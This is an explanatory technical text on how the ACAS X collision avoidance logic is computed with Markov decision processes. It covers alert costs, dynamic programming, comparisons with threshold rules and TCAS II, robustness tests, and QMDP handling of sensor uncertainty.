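
*c*(ω) = *C*(ω) + λ*A*(ω)

where *C* is 1 if an NMAC occurs and 0 if not, and *A* is 1 if the system alerts and 0 if not. The alert cost λ says how bad an alert is compared with an NMAC. The best logic is the one with the lowest average cost over all encounters, weighted by how likely each one is.

In 2010 the designers arbitrarily set λ to 0.1, which makes ten alerts as bad as one NMAC. An alert is then worth giving only if it lowers the probability of an NMAC by more than 0.1. If λ is 0.01, that threshold falls to 0.01.

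The function charges for necessary and unnecessary alerts alike, since nobody can tell them apart when the system alerts.

Once the logic could change its advisories, the designers needed further costs to stop it from changing them too freely. The 2011 report used these:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| NMAC | 1 |
| First alert | 0.01 |
| Strengthening an advisory | 0.009 |
| Reversing an advisory | 0.01 |
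| Each second without an advisory | −0.0001 |

The last entry is a small reward that favors withdrawing an advisory once the danger has passed. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos describe these values as somewhat arbitrary, and later tuning of ACAS X changed them.

Designers can add other penalties in the same way, as long as each depends only on the current state and action. For instance, the state already includes the ownship's vertical rate, so they can discourage disruptive alerts by penalizing the difference between that rate and the one an advisory demands. If a new penalty needs no new state variable, the stored table stays the same size.

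### The Bellman equation

The best action now depends on what the system will do later. An early alert may be a mistake if a better one will be possible in five seconds. The Bellman equation deals with this by defining the cost of a state in terms of the states that can follow it:

*Jₖ*(*s*) = minₐ [ *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σₛ′ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *Jₖ₋₁*(*s*′) ]

- *s* is the current state, and *s*′ is a possible state one second later.
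- *a* is an action: one of the available advisories, or no advisory.
- *k* is the number of seconds left.
- *c*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate cost of taking action *a* in state *s*.
- *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s*′.
- *Jₖ*(*s*) is the lowest expected total cost from *s* onwards, if the system also chooses the best action at every later step.

The sum is the average future cost of an action, and "min" selects the action with the lowest total. No decision remains when time runs out, so *J*₀ is 1 in an NMAC state and 0 elsewhere. The computer uses *J*₀ to calculate *J*₁ for every state, then uses *J*₁ to calculate *J*₂, and so on.

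Dynamic programming avoids following each possible trajectory. Kochenderfer and colleagues wrote in 2012 that the collision avoidance model has more trajectories than there are particles in the universe. But many of these trajectories pass through the same states, and dynamic programming computes the future cost of each state only once.

The logic table stores the cost inside the brackets for every action, not just the name of the best one. A real aircraft is rarely exactly at a grid point, and the system can average the costs at neighbouring points but not actions such as "climb" and "descend". The stored costs also let the system account for uncertain sensor readings.

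### A small example

Suppose the ownship can be level with an intruder, or 100 or 200 ft above or below it, and three steps remain. An NMAC occurs if both aircraft are at the same altitude at the end. Aircraft more than 200 ft apart are safe. Without an advisory, the relative height stays the same with probability ½ and goes up or down by 100 ft with probability ¼ each. A climb advisory adds 100 ft to each outcome, and a descend advisory subtracts 100 ft. The pilot responds at once. The penalty is 1 for an NMAC and 0.1 for each step with an advisory.

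With one step left and both aircraft at the same altitude, doing nothing has an expected cost of ½ × 1 = 0.5, while climbing has an expected cost of 0.1 + ¼ × 1 = 0.35. Descending has the same expected cost as climbing, so the system should alert in either direction. If the ownship is 100 ft above, doing nothing has an expected cost of ¼ × 1 = 0.25. Climbing has an expected cost of 0.1 because it rules out an NMAC.

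These results provide the future costs for the step before. With two steps left and both aircraft at the same altitude:

- No alert costs ½ × 0.35 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.225.
- A climb costs 0.1 + ¼ × 0.35 + ½ × 0.1 + ¼ × 0 = 0.2375.

It is slightly better to wait. If the ownship is 100 ft above, however, waiting costs ¼ × 0.35 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.1375 and a climb costs 0.1 + ¼ × 0.1 = 0.125, so the system should alert. The full table is:

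| Ownship relative to intruder | 3 steps left | 2 steps left | 1 step left | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ft above | 0.044, no alert | 0.025, no alert | 0, no alert | 0 |
| 100 ft above | 0.125, no alert | 0.125, climb | 0.100, climb | 0 |
| Same altitude | 0.175, no alert | 0.225, no alert | 0.350, climb or descend | 1 |
| 100 ft below | 0.125, no alert | 0.125, descend | 0.100, descend | 0 |
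| 200 ft below | 0.044, no alert | 0.025, no alert | 0, no alert | 0 |

With two steps left, the system alerts when the aircraft are 100 ft apart vertically but not when they are at the same altitude, even though being at the same altitude is more dangerous. If it advised a climb from the same altitude, there would be a three-in-four chance of needing another advisory at the next step. Waiting carries no immediate penalty, and half the time the aircraft drift apart, making it clear which direction is better.

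This result depends on applying a penalty at every step. If the example penalized only the first alert, climbing immediately would have a lower expected penalty than waiting. The full model does penalize a first alert only once, but it also penalizes reversals, and a pilot who has started to climb needs time to undo the manoeuvre.

### Reading the policy plots

An engineer can learn very little from reading a table of millions of costs, so the designers plot slices of it. A typical plot has the time to possible collision on one axis and the relative altitude on the other, with a colour showing the lowest-cost action at each point. The other variables stay fixed.

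When both aircraft are level and no advisory is showing, the plot is symmetrical. The logic issues a descend advisory if the intruder is somewhat above and a climb advisory if it is somewhat below. If the altitude difference is large or there is plenty of time, the logic issues no alert.

It also does not alert when fewer than five seconds remain, even if a collision looks certain. The model assumes that pilots always take five seconds to respond, so an alert that late would add a penalty without preventing the collision. This assumption is unrealistic because some pilots respond faster. When the model includes a chance of an immediate response, the alerting region extends towards the moment of collision.

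The plot has another gap at the far end of the alerting region. When the aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the logic alerts later than when they are some distance apart vertically. Kochenderfer and colleagues reported in 2012 that this delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

Their surprise is understandable, because a straight-line projection keeps two level aircraft at the same altitude until they meet, which looks like the case that most needs an early alert. TCAS II can postpone an alert to avoid a crossing, but it has no delay of this kind. In the probabilistic model, two such aircraft 30 seconds apart will probably drift apart without an advisory, and they have only about a one-in-five chance of meeting within 100 ft vertically. If they do not drift apart, a few more seconds will often show whether the ownship should go above or below, and a first advisory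 given then is less likely to need reversing.

One simulated encounter in the 2011 report shows what can happen without the delay. TCAS II issued a climb advisory four seconds into the encounter, when the ownship was 324 ft above a climbing intruder. Ten seconds later the gap had shrunk to 141 ft, and TCAS II reversed the advisory to a descent. The intruder then levelled off and began to descend too, and the aircraft passed 94 ft apart. The computed logic issued no alert until 15 seconds into the encounter, when the expected cost was 0.012 for a descent, 0.013 for no alert and 0.020 for a climb. It then issued a descent advisory and strengthened it eight seconds later, and the aircraft passed 396 ft apart. The designers picked this encounter to illustrate the mechanism, so it isn't evidence of how often the mechanism helps.

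Other slices show choices that would be hard to write as simple rules. If the ownship is climbing at 1,500 ft/min, the logic sometimes issues an advisory to keep climbing through the altitude of an intruder just above, because there is too little time to stop the climb and pass below. If a descend advisory is already showing, the plot divides into regions where the logic continues, strengthens, reverses or withdraws it.

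### The size of the table and the grid

In 2012 Kochenderfer and colleagues reported that the problem had up to 10 million states. The calculation took about 10 minutes on a single thread of a desktop computer, and the table occupied about 300 MB uncompressed. Computers could not have met these demands when engineers first developed TCAS. In flight the system only looks up values and averages them, which takes less than a millisecond.

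A finer grid describes the encounter better but quickly increases the computation required. Halving the spacing for altitude and both vertical rates would multiply the number of states by more than seven. Katz and colleagues describe the choice of grid as a compromise between capturing the important features of an encounter and keeping the calculation manageable.

A coarse grid makes the aircraft appear less predictable than they are. Suppose the relative altitude changes at a steady 250 ft/min, or about 4 ft per second. On a grid with 100 ft spacing, the computer moves about 4% of the probability to the next altitude each second and leaves the rest where it was. After 20 seconds the average altitude is correct, but the calculation has added a standard deviation of about 90 ft, nearly as large as the 100 ft that defines an NMAC.

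The effect appeared in the 2010 tests, which used this spacing. In the version with the steadiest aircraft, the computed logic never brought the conflict rate below 0.006 at any alert rate, while simpler rules that estimated the collision probability from simulated trajectories reached zero. A perfectly solved MDP would have done at least as well as those rules at the same alert rate, and Kochenderfer and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to the grid. The random accelerations in that version had a standard deviation of only 1 ft/s², which produces a real spread of about 73 ft after 20 seconds, so the artificial spread could be as large as the real one. Because the logic table is optimal only for the model on its grid, grid errors can matter as much as errors in the model.

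### When pilots depart from the model

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer tested what happens when pilots behave differently from what the table assumes. They built three tables. One assumed the fixed delay. The other two assumed random delays but differed in what happens when the system changes an advisory and the pilot does not respond to the change. In one model the pilot stops following any advisory, and in the other the pilot keeps following the old one. They then ran each table, and TCAS II, with all three kinds of pilot in 500,000 encounters from the radar-based encounter model. The middle columns give NMACs per 100,000 encounters:

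| Logic | Fixed-delay pilot | Random pilot who drops the old advisory | Random pilot who keeps the old advisory | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built for fixed delay | 5.8 | 14.0 | 9.3 | 11.5% |
| Built for dropping | 5.9 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 12.9% |
| Built for keeping | 7.3 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 13.0% |
| TCAS II | 11.3 | 26.9 | 20.6 | 47.5% |

The table built for a fixed delay did well only with the pilot it assumed. Its NMAC rate rose by 142% with the pilot who drops the old advisory. The table built for that pilot was much less sensitive to how the pilot responded, and with fixed-delay pilots it was about as safe as the fixed-delay table (the difference between 5.8 and 5.9 is well within the statistical error). It raised the alert rate from 11.5% to 12.9%, but the extra alerts seem worth accepting because nobody can guarantee a five-second response. NMACs rose by almost the same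 proportion with TCAS II as with the fixed-delay table, so computing the logic does not alone protect against a wrong pilot model.

A questionable assumption in the pilot model can also change the advice in odd ways. In one slice, both aircraft are level and the pilot is responding to a descend advisory. If the model assumes that pilots may drop the old advisory when they hear a new one, the logic never strengthens the descent, because the new instruction has a three-in-four chance of stopping a pilot who is already descending. If the model assumes that pilots keep following the old advisory, the logic does strengthen the descent in part of the slice.

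Neither random model includes variation in how strongly pilots respond, or pilots who manoeuvre against the advisory, which Kuchar and Drumm found in nearly a quarter of responses. The tests therefore show that the logic can tolerate slow pilots, but provide much less evidence about a case like Überlingen, where one crew descended against an advisory to climb.

### When aircraft depart from the model

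Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos also built a table for random vertical accelerations with a standard deviation of 8 ft/s² and tested it in simulations with standard deviations from 0 to 15 ft/s². Its performance fell as the simulated aircraft became more erratic than the table was built for, but it outperformed TCAS II throughout.

A harder test used the radar-based encounter model, in which aircraft do not move by independent random accelerations. The sample was unusually dangerous, and TCAS II and a table computed with an alert cost of 0.01 both alerted in about 93% of encounters. The probability of an NMAC was 0.0113 with TCAS II and 0.0009 with the table.

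The designers also tried robust dynamic programming, which calculates the cost of each action under several models and uses the highest. With three levels of random acceleration, this lowered the NMAC probability to 0.0003 but raised the alert rate to 96%. Increasing the alert cost to 0.1 lowered the alert rate to 83% but raised the NMAC probability to 0.0029. That is about a fourfold reduction in NMACs compared with TCAS II, based on the report's figures, although the report describes it as a potential tenfold reduction.

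Such tests make the computed logic look best when the simulated aircraft match the model used to compute the table. With perfect sensors and randomly accelerating aircraft, the computed logic had one NMAC per million encounters, against 61 for TCAS II. In encounters from the radar-based model, which is a better guide to real traffic, the figures were 61 and 154. The computed logic's advantage fell from about 60 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1, partly because the second table had a higher penalty for alerting.

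One likely reason for the difference is that the model doesn't represent a pilot's intention to level off at an assigned altitude. It assumes that a climbing aircraft is equally likely to start climbing faster or slower. With a standard deviation of 3 ft/s², an aircraft climbing at 1,500 ft/min has less than a 1% chance of losing all of its vertical speed within ten seconds, although airliners routinely level off at the altitude a controller has assigned. With 8 ft/s² the chance is about 16%, but level aircraft also become much less predictable. Random acceleration is still an improvement on a straight-line projection, which doesn't allow for a level-off at all.

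## Why not alert whenever the collision probability passes a threshold?

Instead of using a table of expected costs, a system could estimate the probability of a collision and alert when it passes a limit, such as 1%. This rule is easy to explain, and like ACAS X it uses a probabilistic model instead of a straight-line projection. Engineers had already tried it. Kochenderfer and colleagues mention work in the late 1980s on TCAS III, a successor to TCAS II that never entered service, and later prototypes for closely spaced parallel approaches and for airspace where pilots choose their own routes.

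Their 2010 report compares three versions of the rule against dynamic programming on a simplified problem. Two aircraft approach head-on and are 20 seconds from their closest point. The system can issue one climb or descend advisory, which it cannot change. A conflict, the counterpart of an NMAC in this problem, occurs if the aircraft are within 100 ft vertically when they meet.

### Three threshold rules

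Each rule requires estimates every second of the probability of a conflict with no alert, with a climb and with a descent. Kochenderfer and colleagues obtained each estimate by simulating 100 random continuations of the encounter. They used importance sampling because, when the probability of a conflict is one in a thousand, 100 ordinary simulations would usually contain no conflicts.

No rule alerts while the probability of a conflict without an alert is at or below the threshold θ. Above θ, the rules differ:

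| Rule | When it alerts, once the risk without an alert exceeds θ |
|---|---|
| Conservative | At once, unless every advisory would increase the risk |
| Conservative delay | When only one advisory still has a risk below θ, or none does |
| Delay | When no advisory has a risk below θ |

All three then issue the advisory with the lowest probability of a conflict.

Suppose θ is 0.1 and the danger is growing. The conservative rule issues a climb advisory as soon as the risk without an alert passes 0.1. The conservative delay rule and the delay rule both wait, because a climb and a descent would each still be safe enough. A few seconds later the risk with a descent also passes 0.1, and the conservative delay rule alerts because a climb is the only good option left. The delay rule waits until the risk with a climb also reaches 0.1.

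With θ at 0.01, the delay rule hardly ever alerted, because at least one advisory nearly always had a conflict probability below 0.01. The rule also has a built-in weakness, because whenever it alerts, even the best advisory has a conflict probability of at least θ.

The conservative delay rule behaved much like the conservative rule, except that it alerted later when the aircraft were at similar altitudes with plenty of time left, because either a climb or a descent would still work. The computed logic also alerts later in such cases, without a hand-written rule for the delay.

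Kochenderfer and colleagues describe a prototype by Lee Yang and James Kuchar that had several thresholds. A low probability of conflict changed the colour of a symbol on the pilot's display, and a higher one triggered a spoken message. The system held back an alert while the pilot still had enough manoeuvres that would bring the probability below 0.05. Counting the remaining manoeuvres is a rough way to judge whether it is safe to wait.

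### What waiting is worth

The probability of a conflict "without an alert" is the probability if the system never alerts. But the system can decide again a second later, with better information. The Bellman equation accounts for those later decisions in the cost of doing nothing now. Winder and Kuchar's *Hazard Avoidance Alerting with Markov Decision Processes* (2004) names this as an advantage of MDPs over standard ways of designing alerts.

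Suppose the probability of a conflict is 0.10 and an alert now would cut it to 0.02. If the system waits one second, there is a 50% chance that the threat will be gone. Otherwise the probability will rise to 0.20, and an alert then would cut it to 0.05. The penalty is 1 for a conflict and λ = 0.05 for an alert.

| Choice | Probability of an alert | Probability of a conflict | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
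| Alert now | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07 |
| Wait, then alert if the threat remains | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.05 |
| Never alert | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Waiting has the lowest expected cost, although it is slightly more dangerous than alerting now. Over 1,000 such encounters, waiting would lead to five more conflicts and 500 fewer alerts, or 100 alerts avoided for each extra conflict. With λ at 0.05, the break-even point is 20 alerts avoided per extra conflict.

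A conservative rule with a threshold of 0.15 would make the same choices here, but the same threshold would apply in every other encounter. In a second kind of encounter, the collision probabilities now could be the same, 0.10 without an alert and 0.02 with one, but an alert a second later would come too late to help. The best choice would then be to alert at once, at an expected cost of 0.07 against 0.10 for waiting. The rule would wait, because both probabilities are below 0.15.

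The dynamic programming policy waits in the first kind of encounter and alerts in the second. A rule based only on the current conflict probabilities cannot do this, because those probabilities are the same in both. If the two kinds are equally common, the dynamic programming policy has an average penalty of 0.06, compared with 0.07 for alerting at once in both and 0.075 for waiting in both.

Kochenderfer and colleagues give a more extreme counterexample with two decisions. An alert at the first step leaves a probability γ of a conflict, strictly between 0 and 1. If the system waits, a conflict is certain unless it alerts at the second step, which always prevents the conflict. The dynamic programming policy waits, alerts at the second step and has no conflicts. At any threshold below 1, the conservative and conservative delay rules alert at the first step, because the probability of a conflict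 without an alert is 1, and so they have a conflict with probability γ.

The delay rule, as the 2010 report defines it, waits at the first step if θ is higher than γ, so the report isn't quite right that any rule based only on current conflict probabilities would alert then. But the delay rule does no better. At the second step an alert would still bring the risk below θ, so the rule waits again and the conflict happens. All three rules therefore perform worse than dynamic programming at every threshold, though for different reasons.

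Alerting later can work better when the system does not yet know whether the intruder will pass above or below. In the 2010 problem, the system could not reverse an advisory in the wrong direction. Later versions could, with a penalty, which makes an early mistake less serious.

### Operating characteristic curves

Comparing two alerting systems at a single setting often doesn't show which is better. The 2010 prototype alerted far less often than TCAS II but had about twice as many NMACs, and a lower penalty for alerting would have produced more alerts and fewer NMACs. The designers therefore needed to compare the two methods across a range of settings.

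A system operating characteristic (SOC) curve shows the trade-off between unnecessary alerts and collisions. It is based on the receiver operating characteristic curve from signal detection, which plots a detector's correct detections against its false alarms as its threshold changes. Kuchar (1997) applied SOC curves to road vehicles in *Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles*. The curves could help a designer place the alerting threshold or compare sensors, and Kuchar's method could also compare braking with swerving.

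Kochenderfer and colleagues drew two versions of the plot. The first shows the probability that an alert is successful against the probability that it is unnecessary. The second shows the share of encounters without a conflict against the share with an alert. The second is easier to interpret because the first counts every false alarm as a success.

To draw the curve for dynamic programming, the designers choose a value of λ, compute the table, run it in simulation and plot the result as one point. They then repeat the process with other values. The one-second example above gives three points:

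| Alert cost λ | Best choice | Encounters with an alert | Encounters without a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | Alert now | 100% | 98% |
| 0.01 to 0.15 | Wait, then alert if needed | 50% | 97.5% |
| Above 0.15 | Never alert | 0% | 90% |

The best choice changes when λ equals the slope of a line between neighboring points. Alerting in half the encounters instead of none prevents 0.15 conflicts per extra alert, but extending alerts to the other half prevents only 0.01. λ sets the point on the curve where further alerts stop being worthwhile.

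### Why no other policy can do better

A policy is a complete rule for choosing an action in every state. The 2010 report proves two properties of the policy that dynamic programming finds for a given λ:

- No other policy has the same alert rate and fewer conflicts.
- No other policy has the same conflict rate and fewer alerts.

The proof is short. Let *p*_C(π) be the probability that an encounter ends in a conflict under policy π, and *p*_A(π) the probability that it includes an alert. The cost function charges for each at most once per encounter, so the average cost is

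*J*(π) = *p*_C(π) + λ *p*_A(π)

Let π* be the policy with the lowest average cost. A policy with the same alert rate and fewer conflicts would have a lower average cost than π*, so no such policy exists. Likewise, if λ is greater than zero, no policy has the same conflict rate as π* and fewer alerts.

Economists call such a policy Pareto optimal. The proof also covers costs for other events, provided each can occur only once per encounter, so no other policy can make one event less likely without making another more likely.

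A Pareto-optimal policy can still strike a bad balance between conflicts and alerts. A system that never alerts is Pareto optimal, because every policy with fewer conflicts has more alerts. The result also does not directly cover the share of alerts that are unnecessary, because that share is not a term in the cost function. This matters little in realistic encounters, where nearly all alerts are unnecessary, so lowering the alert rate removes almost only unnecessary alerts.

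The guarantee holds only if the model is correct, the grid is fine enough, and the system knows the exact state of both aircraft. *Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors* (2010) raises the concern that an inaccurate model could leave weaknesses in the deployed system.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tested one way the model can be wrong. They simulated aircraft whose random vertical accelerations had a standard deviation of 8 ft/s², using tables computed for values from 0 to 15 ft/s². Tables computed for larger values produced more alerts and fewer NMACs. But NMACs were already close to their minimum when the assumed value was correct, so overstating the uncertainty mostly added alerts.

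### How close the simple rules came

Kochenderfer and colleagues then compared the methods by simulating 10,000 encounters for each point on a curve. The aircraft started up to 500 ft apart vertically, each climbing or descending at up to 1,000 ft/min. The random vertical accelerations had a standard deviation of 1, 2 or 3 ft/s², and the system had perfect information about both aircraft. Without any alerts, about 80% of the encounters ended without a conflict.

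With a low alert cost, the computed logic avoided a conflict in up to 99% of encounters, but it alerted very often. It generally performed worse as the aircraft became less predictable. The researchers also ran a simplified version of TCAS II at six altitudes, because its thresholds change with altitude. Most of its alerts were successful, but most were also unnecessary, as one would expect from rules that aim for a vertical separation well above the 100 ft that defines a conflict.

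The three threshold rules performed similarly. The conservative rule was nearly always the best, and it tended to need fewer alerts than the others for the same level of safety. It is called conservative because it alerts earliest at any given threshold, but a designer can raise its threshold until it alerts no more often than the others. To cover the whole curve for the delay rule, the researchers had to use thresholds as low as 10⁻³⁰, which are too low to be meaningful as levels of acceptable risk.

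In some regions, the threshold rules did better than dynamic programming. With the steadiest aircraft, they could eliminate conflicts altogether, but the dynamic programming logic could not, mainly because its grid was coarse. This is consistent with the proof, which requires a fine enough grid.

This experiment therefore does not show that dynamic programming beats a good threshold rule in practice. Kochenderfer and colleagues themselves thought that threshold rules might come close to the optimum. In 2011 Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tested their improved logic against TCAS II. Because TCAS II uses no probabilities, those tests cannot separate the benefit of planning for later decisions from the benefit of using a probabilistic model.

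Another reason to prefer dynamic programming is that it does most of the computation in advance, whereas a threshold rule based on simulation has to generate many trajectories during the flight. Dynamic programming also penalizes changes of advisory. Kochenderfer and colleagues suggested that a threshold rule could switch whenever a different advisory had a lower probability of conflict, but that rule has no penalty for switching, so small changes in the estimates could send the pilot up and then down again.

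Threshold rules have an advantage when there are many variables. Each additional intruder multiplies the number of states in a table but adds only one aircraft to a simulation. For this reason, Kochenderfer and colleagues expected methods based on conflict probabilities to handle several intruders better.

### Choosing the alert cost

It is hard to say directly how many unwanted alerts are as bad as one NMAC. The curve lets designers start from a requirement instead:

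- **A required level of safety.** They choose the highest λ that still meets it, which gives the fewest alerts.
- **A maximum alert rate.** They choose the lowest λ that stays within it, which gives the fewest conflicts.
- **A maximum rate of unnecessary alerts.** They use the other version of the curve and choose the λ with the highest rate of successful alerts within the limit.

In the one-second example, suppose the requirement is that at most 3% of encounters end in a conflict. Alerting now and waiting both meet it, but waiting produces half as many alerts. Any λ between 0.01 and 0.15 gives the waiting policy, so the designers don't need to agree on an exact value.

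Fixing λ without looking at the curve is also risky, because in this example raising it from 0.009 to 0.011 halves the number of alerts. Such jumps are usually smaller when the results average over many different encounters, but a working system has had the same problem.

In *Multi-Objective Optimisation of Safety Related Systems* (2005), Everson and Fieldsend studied the Short Term Conflict Alert system, which warns British air traffic controllers when two aircraft may be about to come too close. Specialists still tuned its roughly 1,500 parameters by hand, using a database of 170,000 pairs of aircraft tracks. Other researchers had tried to automate the tuning by combining genuine alerts, nuisance alerts and warning time in a single weighted score. Everson and Fieldsend pointed out that nobody knew the right weights in advance, and that a slight difference in the shape of the trade-off curve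 could lead to a drastically different setting.

Everson and Fieldsend instead used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters the parameters and keeps the changes that help, to find a range of good trade-offs for the operators to choose from. The method improved on the hand-tuned setting. However, it adjusted only the parameters of the existing rules, so it could not find a better policy outside what those rules could express.

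In 2011, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos plotted a curve for ACAS X by varying the cost of a first alert from 0 to 1 while keeping the other costs fixed. In 100,000 simulations per point, they found that the computed logic could match or exceed the safety of TCAS II with far fewer alerts. The encounters were head-on and came from the same model used to generate the table, which gave the computed logic the most favourable conditions.

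During this early work, λ varied from 0.1 in 2010 to 0.001 when the designers extended the logic to three dimensions.

A value of λ chosen this way also depends on the simulated encounters. The same λ will produce many alerts in a set of dangerous encounters and few in ordinary traffic, so designers have to use realistic traffic to check whether the system will stay within a limit on alerts in service.

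## How does ACAS X choose an advisory from uncertain sensor data?

The logic table gives the expected cost of each advisory in an exactly known situation, but in flight the sensors measure the intruder's position with errors, and nothing directly measures whether the pilot has started to follow an advisory. ACAS X therefore calculates the probability of each possible situation, looks up the costs for all of them, and chooses the advisory with the lowest average cost, weighted by those probabilities.

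The method handles two kinds of uncertainty separately. The computation of the table accounts for uncertainty about what the aircraft and pilots will do next, which would exist even with perfect sensors. Imperfect sensors also make the aircraft's current positions uncertain, and the system accounts for this in flight, when it consults the table. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos point out that aircraft with different sensors can use the same table because it does not depend on the sensors.

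### One second of operation

Each second, ACAS X takes new measurements of an intruder's distance, bearing and altitude from the intruder's transponder replies. At five nautical miles, a typical bearing error of 10 degrees is about 5,300 ft sideways, so the system can judge an intruder's distance much better than whether it will pass to one side. Transponders report altitude in steps of 25 ft or, in some aircraft, 100 ft. The 2011 report used the same sensor errors as the 2010 tests.

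ACAS X next tracks the intruder using a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating position and speed from noisy data. The filter predicts where the intruder should be now from the previous second's estimate. It then moves the prediction towards the new measurement, and moves it further if the measurement is precise compared with the prediction. This produces a bell-shaped probability distribution over the intruder's position and velocity. One filter handles horizontal motion and another handles altitude and vertical rate.

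A probability distribution over the possible states is called a belief state. The general rule for updating it comes from Bayes' theorem:

*b*′(*s*′) ∝ *O*(*s*′, *o*) Σₛ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *b*(*s*)

Here *b*(*s*) is the previous probability of state *s*, *T* is the transition probability from the Bellman equation, and *O*(*s*′, *o*) is the probability of the new measurement *o* if the true state is *s*′. The symbol ∝ means that the computer scales the results to add up to 1.

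The system uses the same rule to estimate whether the pilot is responding. Suppose that, just after a first advisory, the model puts the probability of a response at 1/6. The ownship's vertical rate then changes in a way that is four times as likely if the pilot is responding as if the pilot is not. The weights become 4 × 1/6 for a response and 1 × 5/6 for no response, so the probability of a response rises from 0.17 to 0.44. In one simulated encounter in the 2011 report, this probability was still only 0.9 ten seconds after the pilot began to follow a strengthened advisory. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos warn that the filter may become unstable if pilots behave in ways that the response model does not explain.

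The system then replaces the continuous distribution over horizontal motion with a small set of representative weighted samples. It pairs each sample with every possible state of the pilot and multiplies the sample's weight by the probability of that state. For example, a horizontal sample with a weight of 0.3 and a pilot state with a probability of 0.44 give a combined weight of about 0.13.

The designers of the 2011 version left the intruder's altitude and vertical rate out of this process. They used a single best estimate of each to save computing time, because they expected the uncertainty to be small. That is reasonable when altitude is reported in 25 ft steps, but with 100 ft steps the true altitude can be 50 ft from the reported one, which is half the vertical distance that defines an NMAC.

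The system then looks up each sample's costs in the table. A sample usually falls between grid points, so the system averages the costs at the neighbouring points, giving more weight to the closer ones. For example, if the cost of a climb is 0.030 at a relative altitude of 200 ft and 0.020 at 300 ft, its cost at 240 ft is 0.026. The two vertical rates also fall between grid values, so the full calculation averages up to eight points. For each horizontal sample, the system also averages over the distribution of τ, the time to loss of horizontal separation.

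### Averaging over the possible situations

The system now has a cost for every advisory in every sample. It chooses the action

π(*b*) = arg minₐ Σₛ *b*(*s*) *J*(*s*, *a*)

where *J*(*s*, *a*) is the stored cost of action *a* in state *s*, and "arg min" means the action that gives the lowest value. This rule is known as QMDP. The simpler alternative is to find the most likely state and take the best action for that state alone.

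The two rules can disagree. Suppose the sensors allow two situations, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4:

| Action | Cost in situation 1 (0.6) | Cost in situation 2 (0.4) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.172 |
| Descend | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.188 |
| No alert | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.054 |

Giving no alert yet has the lowest weighted average because it is nearly as good as the best advisory in either situation. Climbing is the best action in situation 1, which is more likely, but by far the worst in situation 2. A climb has the lowest average only when the probability of situation 1 is above about 0.92, and a descent only when it is below about 0.14.

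TCAS II uses single estimates and has extra rules for when they are poor. According to Katz and colleagues, it withholds an RA if the intruder's track is highly uncertain. QMDP needs no such rule because the certainty it requires depends on the penalty for a mistake. If the penalty for a wrong climb in the example were 0.10 instead of 0.40, a probability of 0.8 would be enough to justify a climb.

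### The assumption behind QMDP

A decision problem with uncertain measurements is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Solving it exactly would require finding the best action for every belief state, not just for every state. With 8.7 million states, a belief state is a list of 8.7 million probabilities. There are infinitely many such lists, so designers have to approximate the solution.

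QMDP accounts for present uncertainty but assumes it will vanish by the next step, one second later, because the stored costs come from a model in which the system always knows the exact state.

This does most harm when an action would itself provide information. For example, a drone with only a forward-facing camera could turn to check for an intruder. The turn carries a small penalty but gives a better view. QMDP gives that view no value because it assumes that all uncertainty will be gone a second later whether or not the drone turns, so it would never choose a turn just to look.

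ACAS X's advisories have little effect on the quality of its measurements, because the intruder's transponder replies whether the ownship climbs, descends or stays level. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos therefore expected the approximation to work well.

But assuming that the right direction will be known a second later also makes waiting look better than it is. In the example, the penalty for waiting is only 0.05 or 0.06 because of this assumption. If the measurements still can't distinguish the two situations by then, the system has to make the same choice with less time left.

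Persistent sensor errors make this more likely. The 2011 sensor model has no lasting bias, but Katz and colleagues note that real bearing errors are correlated over time. Averaging 25 measurements with independent bearing errors of 10 degrees reduces the error to about 2 degrees, but averaging doesn't reduce an error that is the same every time. When errors are correlated, a filter that assumes they are independent will produce a belief state that is too narrow, and QMDP will average over too few possibilities.

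Researchers have tried to solve the POMDP more fully. *Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance using Continuous-State POMDPs* (Bai, Hsu and colleagues, 2011) reported a collision risk up to 70 times lower than with earlier POMDP models. Those models were two-dimensional and used discrete states, so the figure does not show how much less safe QMDP is than a fuller solution.

### How much does using the uncertainty help?

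Katz and colleagues credit part of ACAS X's improvement over TCAS II to its use of uncertainty information. The simulations in the 2011 report measure that contribution only indirectly. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos ran the computed logic and TCAS II with perfect sensors and with the sensor errors described above. They tested the computed logic with the distribution of τ, which depends partly on bearing, and with a single estimate of τ that doesn't depend on bearing.

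These are the results for encounters from the radar-based model, with the perfect-sensor figure first in each cell:

| Measure | Distribution of τ | Single τ | TCAS II |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMACs per million encounters | 61 → 70 | 37 → 34 | 154 → 143 |
| Encounters with an alert | 11.6% → 20.1% | 40.2% → 39.2% | 46.6% → 50.3% |
| Encounters with a strengthened advisory | 5.4% → 10.7% | 2.6% → 5.3% | 1.2% → 1.2% |

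With realistic sensor errors, the version that used the distribution had about half as many NMACs as TCAS II and alerted less than half as often. But sensor errors raised its alert rate by 73%. A likely reason is that when the bearing is uncertain, the system is less often able to rule out a collision with an intruder that will pass to one side. A new sensor may not need a new table, but designers still have to test the two together because the sensor can change the alert rate a great deal.

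The comparison between the two versions of the computed logic is less clear-cut. With noisy sensors, using the distribution instead of a single value halved the alert rate but doubled the number of NMACs, avoiding roughly 5,300 alerts for each extra NMAC. The test weighted one NMAC the same as 100 alerts, so the distribution was much better by the designers' own measure, even counting the extra strengthened advisories. Someone who cared mainly about NMACs would prefer the single value. A fair test would compare their operating characteristic curves.

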